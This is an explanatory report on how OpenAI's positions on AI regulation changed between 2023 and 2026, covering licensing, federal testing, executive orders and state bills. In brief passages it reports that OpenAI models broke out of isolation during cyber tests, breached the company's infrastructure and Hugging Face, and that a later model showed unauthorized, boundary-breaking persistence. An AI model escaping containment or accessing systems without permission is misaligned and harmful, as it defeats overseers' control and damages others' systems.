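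Altman replied on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI failed, other companies should carry on. He said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for semiconductor factories in the United States. He also thought governments might build and own data centers, provided they kept the profits. OpenAI had by then committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and he expected its annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025.

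His denial is fairly consistent with the October letter, in which Lehane requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and suppliers of materials, not for OpenAI's data centers. It is less consistent with the March submission, in which Lehane included government guarantees among the ways to help finance AI infrastructure. Friar's idea was not far from federal policy. In July, Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support for large data center projects, with loan guarantees as one option.

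The argument over guarantees also drew attention away from the tax credit. A guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the borrower fails to pay, but a credit costs them money even when the project succeeds. In his post, Altman ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but did not withdraw the request for a tax credit.

### Why the position changed

Altman's own explanation was that he had learned more about how government works. This is hard to test because he never said what he had learned. Other people have offered several explanations that are more specific.

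OpenAI's need for money and electricity may explain why Altman turned against licensing. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, reported that half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly 20 percent of the company now worked in sales. Lenders who finance data centers depend on OpenAI's future revenue, which a regulator could delay by delaying a model. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since the license disappeared from Altman's requests in July 2024, just as large construction projects appeared. But a company that needs permits doesn't necessarily have to oppose licenses, and OpenAI was already short of chips when it proposed one.

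Washington had also changed. In 2023 Altman answered senators who regretted having failed to regulate social media, and in 2025 he faced a chairman who described even government guidance documents as Orwellian. Goldman noted that Altman met little pushback in 2025 and barely mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. The political change probably explains why he used the word "disastrous" and much of his patriotic language. It cannot explain why he stopped asking for a license, because he had stopped while Biden was still president.

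OpenAI most often cited competition with China as its reason for opposing approval before release. A review that applied only to American companies could shrink a lead that OpenAI already considered narrow. Yet when Cruz asked how big a deal China's DeepSeek was, Altman said, "Not a huge deal." In 2023, when he still wanted the agency, he had also raised the danger of falling behind China.

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023 and believed him then, later doubted that Altman had meant his licensing proposal. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, accused him of an about-face and said he was "effectively trying to block AI regulation at every turn". Marcus thinks Altman is very good at telling people what they want to hear. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act and Altman's failure to tell the senators in 2023 about an indirect stake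 in the company. "At every turn" is too strong, because Altman endorsed risk-based rules and a federal framework at the 2025 hearing. An internal OpenAI draft from 2023 also supported licenses, which suggests that the proposal was not only a performance for the Senate.

A related theory is that OpenAI wanted the license to keep out competitors. If so, it had more reason to want one in 2025, when it faced DeepSeek and many more free models, than in 2023. The theory can be true only if the company had concluded that a license would by then slow it down more than its rivals.

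In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, was as harsh as Marcus. He described a "pivot to jingoism" and opposition to all meaningful regulation, and took "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" to mean no regulation at all. Relying on Lima-Strong's mistaken summary, he asked whether OpenAI planned to stop vetting its models, which Altman had not suggested. His broader reading holds up better, because everything Altman accepted at the hearing was voluntary, already OpenAI's practice, or too vague to oblige the company to do anything. Mowshowitz also guessed, more mildly, that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the "vibes".

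In 2023 Altman had wanted licenses only for future systems far stronger than those on sale, whereas Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general. On the most charitable reading, Altman hardly changed his mind, because he could oppose that process and still support the narrower licenses. However, he did not draw that distinction for Cruz, and at TED he had rejected the licensing agency itself. He also told the committee in written testimony that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, so by that forecast the systems that the license was meant for were less than four years away.

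## 2026: Government review arrives and OpenAI asks for binding rules

At the end of 2025, OpenAI still wanted government testing of its models to be voluntary. The Trump administration then began deciding which customers could use a new OpenAI model, and by September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to make testing compulsory.

The year's first policy paper was vaguer. On April 6, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, 13 pages on how to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. Its ideas included public wealth funds, a shorter working week, audits of AI companies and incident reporting. Goldman (2026) collected reactions in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that such large social changes would not happen on their own, and that on this reading the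 paper was communications work "to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

Goldman's headline attributed that phrase to critics in general, but only Leicht used it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones. But he objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that had campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Calvin hoped that OpenAI would now stop attacking politicians for policies it had come to endorse. On June 1, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI accepted a responsibility to be clear about its policy positions and advocacy.

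### June: compulsory tests, but no approval

The next day OpenAI released a much more specific plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a federal law requiring the most capable models to be evaluated before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate them once it had enough experts and equipment. This was a change from March 2025, when OpenAI had called participation in federal testing "purely voluntary".

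OpenAI proposed making evaluation before deployment compulsory, but said CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Whether or not CAISI was ready, companies would also have to assess severe risks, publish their safety procedures, report critical incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI wrote that the law should give no "blanket safe harbors" from liability, although in 2025 it had asked for liability protection in exchange for voluntary testing. It still wanted state laws on frontier safety preempted, but now by a federal law with binding duties.

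Altman made the same case in Washington that week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that Altman urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal sign-off and to fund testing at the Commerce Department instead. He also wanted the government to hire more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Stanciuc relied on people familiar with Altman's message, but the blueprint takes the same position in writing.

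The best independent analysis of the plan is the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which takes its title from the blueprint and examines each provision. The institute was most concerned about the order of events. Congress could override state laws in a day, but it could take years to agree on methods for measuring the risks, define terms such as "severe risk", and build a supply of qualified assessors. If preemption came first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system worked. The deadline makes this worse because an understaffed CAISI would miss it more often, and developers could then go ahead.

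Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a framework, modeled on aviation safety, that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of any model that failed its tests. Anthropic faces the same Chinese competitors as OpenAI, so competition with China cannot by itself explain why OpenAI refused to give the evaluator that power.

On June 8, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) for an international organization that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They wrote that the company had "long believed" in such a body. That is true of 2023, but by January 2025 the company had reduced the idea to a US-led coalition working on shared standards. They did not mention inspections, which had been central to the 2023 version. They also set a goal of automating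 AI research, and thought AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that people would need such systems to make enough progress on safety. This is plausible, but the same systems would also speed up the development that the international body might have to slow.

### The voluntary review becomes a gate

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, the day OpenAI released its blueprint. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models. The government could have access for up to 30 days before a developer began even a limited release to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

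The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The threshold was secret, but it was based on capability rather than compute, as Altman had preferred in 2023. The framework also gave the leading role to an intelligence agency instead of CAISI. According to Lawfare, which covers law and national security, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access. The White House canceled a signing ceremony for that draft after calls from David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some objectors feared that a voluntary review could lead to mandatory licensing.

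Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. But this limits only the powers that the section grants. The government kept its existing powers, including export controls.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on July 1. On June 24, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office. Stan called it the first time Washington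 had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on June 26, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

Several commentators concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on June 26, citing the restrictions on Anthropic and GPT-5.6 as proof that the testing program was involuntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

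They are right about the effect, but the legal position is less clear. OpenAI agreed to the government's request to wait, so nobody found out whether the government could have forced it to. Anthropic had lost access to its own market twelve days earlier, which gave OpenAI a good reason not to refuse. In one respect the arrangement was stricter than the license Altman proposed in 2023, because he had never suggested that the government should choose a licensed developer's customers. But it lacked the published safety standards and independent audits he had wanted alongside the license.

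OpenAI publicly complained about the lack of rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote on July 15 that neither an "undefined federal process" nor a patchwork of state laws would produce a coherent safety system. He found it understandable that officials were testing models before their framework was complete, but he wanted consistent standards and timelines. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it.

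By September the government had also reviewed Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model and the first the company rated "critical" for cyber capabilities. Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He noted that it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He expected close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to become more important.

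Altman also told Axios that when he testified in 2023, he had expected Congress to create a basic framework for advanced AI. He said Congress had failed to do so because the technology moved quickly and it was difficult to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. Those reasons are plausible, but he left out his own part. By mid-2024 he had stopped asking for licensing, and in 2025 he told senators that a system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

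### The September 9 request to Congress

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke out of the systems meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI cited this incident and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

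In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) then asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned. He wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. For the details of the federal law, he relied on the June blueprint, which included common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

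He added two duties that reflected the summer's events. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, such as breaking set boundaries to reach a goal, and show that their safeguards worked. They would also have to promptly notify an organization in writing if a model bypassed the organization's security without permission and then accessed, changed or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

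The rules would apply to models with certain capabilities, and Lehane expected the rules to cover a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. He did not say which capabilities would count or who would set the threshold. CAISI and independent assessors would evaluate the models. He did not name a government body that could block a release, and he did not withdraw the June statement that CAISI should not have that power.

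Lehane also wrote that governments should establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. If a law made those bars binding, a government could halt a model even before its release, which would be a stronger power than any in the blueprint. If they were only common standards, each company would still decide for itself when to slow or stop. Lehane did not say which he meant, but he promised that OpenAI would stop work on any system it could not make safe enough.

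In the post, Lehane described an alignment-evaluation gate as a safeguard that OpenAI had introduced for Astra's wider use inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, misread this and listed compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment among the laws OpenAI requested.

Altman's three proposals of 2023 offer a way to measure the new request:

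| Altman in May 2023 | OpenAI in June and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agency that licenses developers above a capability threshold and can revoke the license | CAISI evaluates the most capable models and recommends safeguards. The developer decides on release |
| Safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before deployment | Compulsory evaluation, but no requirement to pass. The developer publishes the results and its response |
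| Independent audits of whether a model meets the standards | Yearly audits of the company's compliance, and periodic technical assessments by certified organizations |

OpenAI had developed the third proposal furthest. Its yearly audit would partly check whether a company followed its own safety framework, which is easier to satisfy than an outside standard. The technical assessments would be more demanding because they would cover powerful models that a company uses internally but has not released. Altman's 2023 proposals focused on the period before deployment and barely covered internal use.

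### State bills and the FRONTIER Act

Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. SB 1119 would require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by minors. AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders to guard against AI-assisted biological weapons.

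OpenAI gave up fairly little by endorsing these bills. As Lehane described them, the first two would help create the auditing profession without forcing frontier developers to use it, and the duties in AB 1864 would fall on other companies. Only SB 1119 would directly regulate a product like ChatGPT. Stanciuc reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of the four on September 8, the day before the endorsement, although Lehane wrote that all four were on their way to him. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills and reconsidered after a recent jump in capabilities.

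The more significant change was in OpenAI's position on state frontier laws. In 2024 it had opposed SB 1047, which included yearly outside audits, partly because it wanted federal regulation instead. By 2026 it supported frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism," in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress then adopts. He still thought, as OpenAI had argued in 2024, that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

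On September 15, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that Lehane had endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a roundtable with lawmakers. The bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925 in the House, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. CBS News called this OpenAI's first support for a federal requirement of outside assessment, but OpenAI had asked for the same requirement in its June blueprint. The bill may have been the first of its kind that the company backed. It was still before Congress in mid-September, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

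### Whom the rules would favor

Critics told OpenAI and Anthropic, as they had told Altman in 2023, that regulation could help the leading laboratories and hold back smaller competitors. Stanciuc had the same suspicion about the September request, writing that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

Lehane answered that the law should exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also warned against using frontier rules to restrict open models, most of which he thought competed on cost and control. He argued that the existing system concentrated power because a few laboratories largely wrote their own safety rules, and that public standards would reduce that concentration.

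The last argument is the strongest, and OpenAI had not made it so directly in 2023. For a company growing toward the frontier, the exemption has the same weakness as the 2023 threshold. But a regulator that can't refuse permission can't easily keep a rival out. By dropping the license, OpenAI weakened the case that it wanted to exclude competitors, but it also weakened the government's ability to stop a dangerous model.

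### Compute and electricity

OpenAI treated computing power as a national asset in its 2026 safety proposals and asked for few domestic controls on it. In the June blueprint, it called for tighter export controls and investment in the compute, energy and infrastructure needed to keep the American lead. It described that lead as a "frontier safety strategy", arguing that the government would need computing capacity to evaluate and deploy advanced systems for national security.

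CAISI needs computers to test models, and OpenAI asked for the agency to have access to classified ones. But testing a model takes far less compute than training one, so the need for tests can justify only a small part of the construction OpenAI wanted. The blueprint's reporting duties did not cover the size or location of large computing clusters, which Biden's 2023 order had required owners to disclose.

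The blueprint left electricity and environmental policy to the states, and Lehane repeated this in July. OpenAI's version of preemption would therefore stop states from writing their own rules for frontier models but still let them regulate the electricity that data centers use. States could still decide how to divide the cost of new power lines, which matters to households worried about their bills.

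*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a sequel to the blueprint, came closer to proposing regulation of computing providers. OpenAI wanted governments to require developers, users, and services that host and run AI models to secure the systems they control. The proposal resembles OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of licenses for computing providers, but it would require them to meet a security duty without needing a license.

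### Slowing down without a law

*Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on September 14 Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that companies could begin without legislation or an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such an exemption so that laboratories could agree to slow down without legal risk. Altman said OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", a documented argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly.

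This moves the check earlier than a pre-release test, so it resembles the license to create a model that OpenAI supported in June 2023. Both require predicting a model's capability in advance, which is difficult, but OpenAI now makes the prediction and judges the case itself.

Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The delay is good evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if managers and safety staff disagreed, which is when an outside body's power to block a release would matter most.

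OpenAI described those checks on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when customers use them. The post also covers how OpenAI responds to incidents and discloses them.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explained that a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Unlike the yearly cap on growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023, these limits would apply to the level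 a model reaches, regardless of how fast it gets there.

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring that level with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers can track perplexity during training, which avoids part of the problem with capability thresholds. But later training can make a model much more capable without improving its score, and companies would need to test their models on the same text to compare them fairly. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to a company that didn't.
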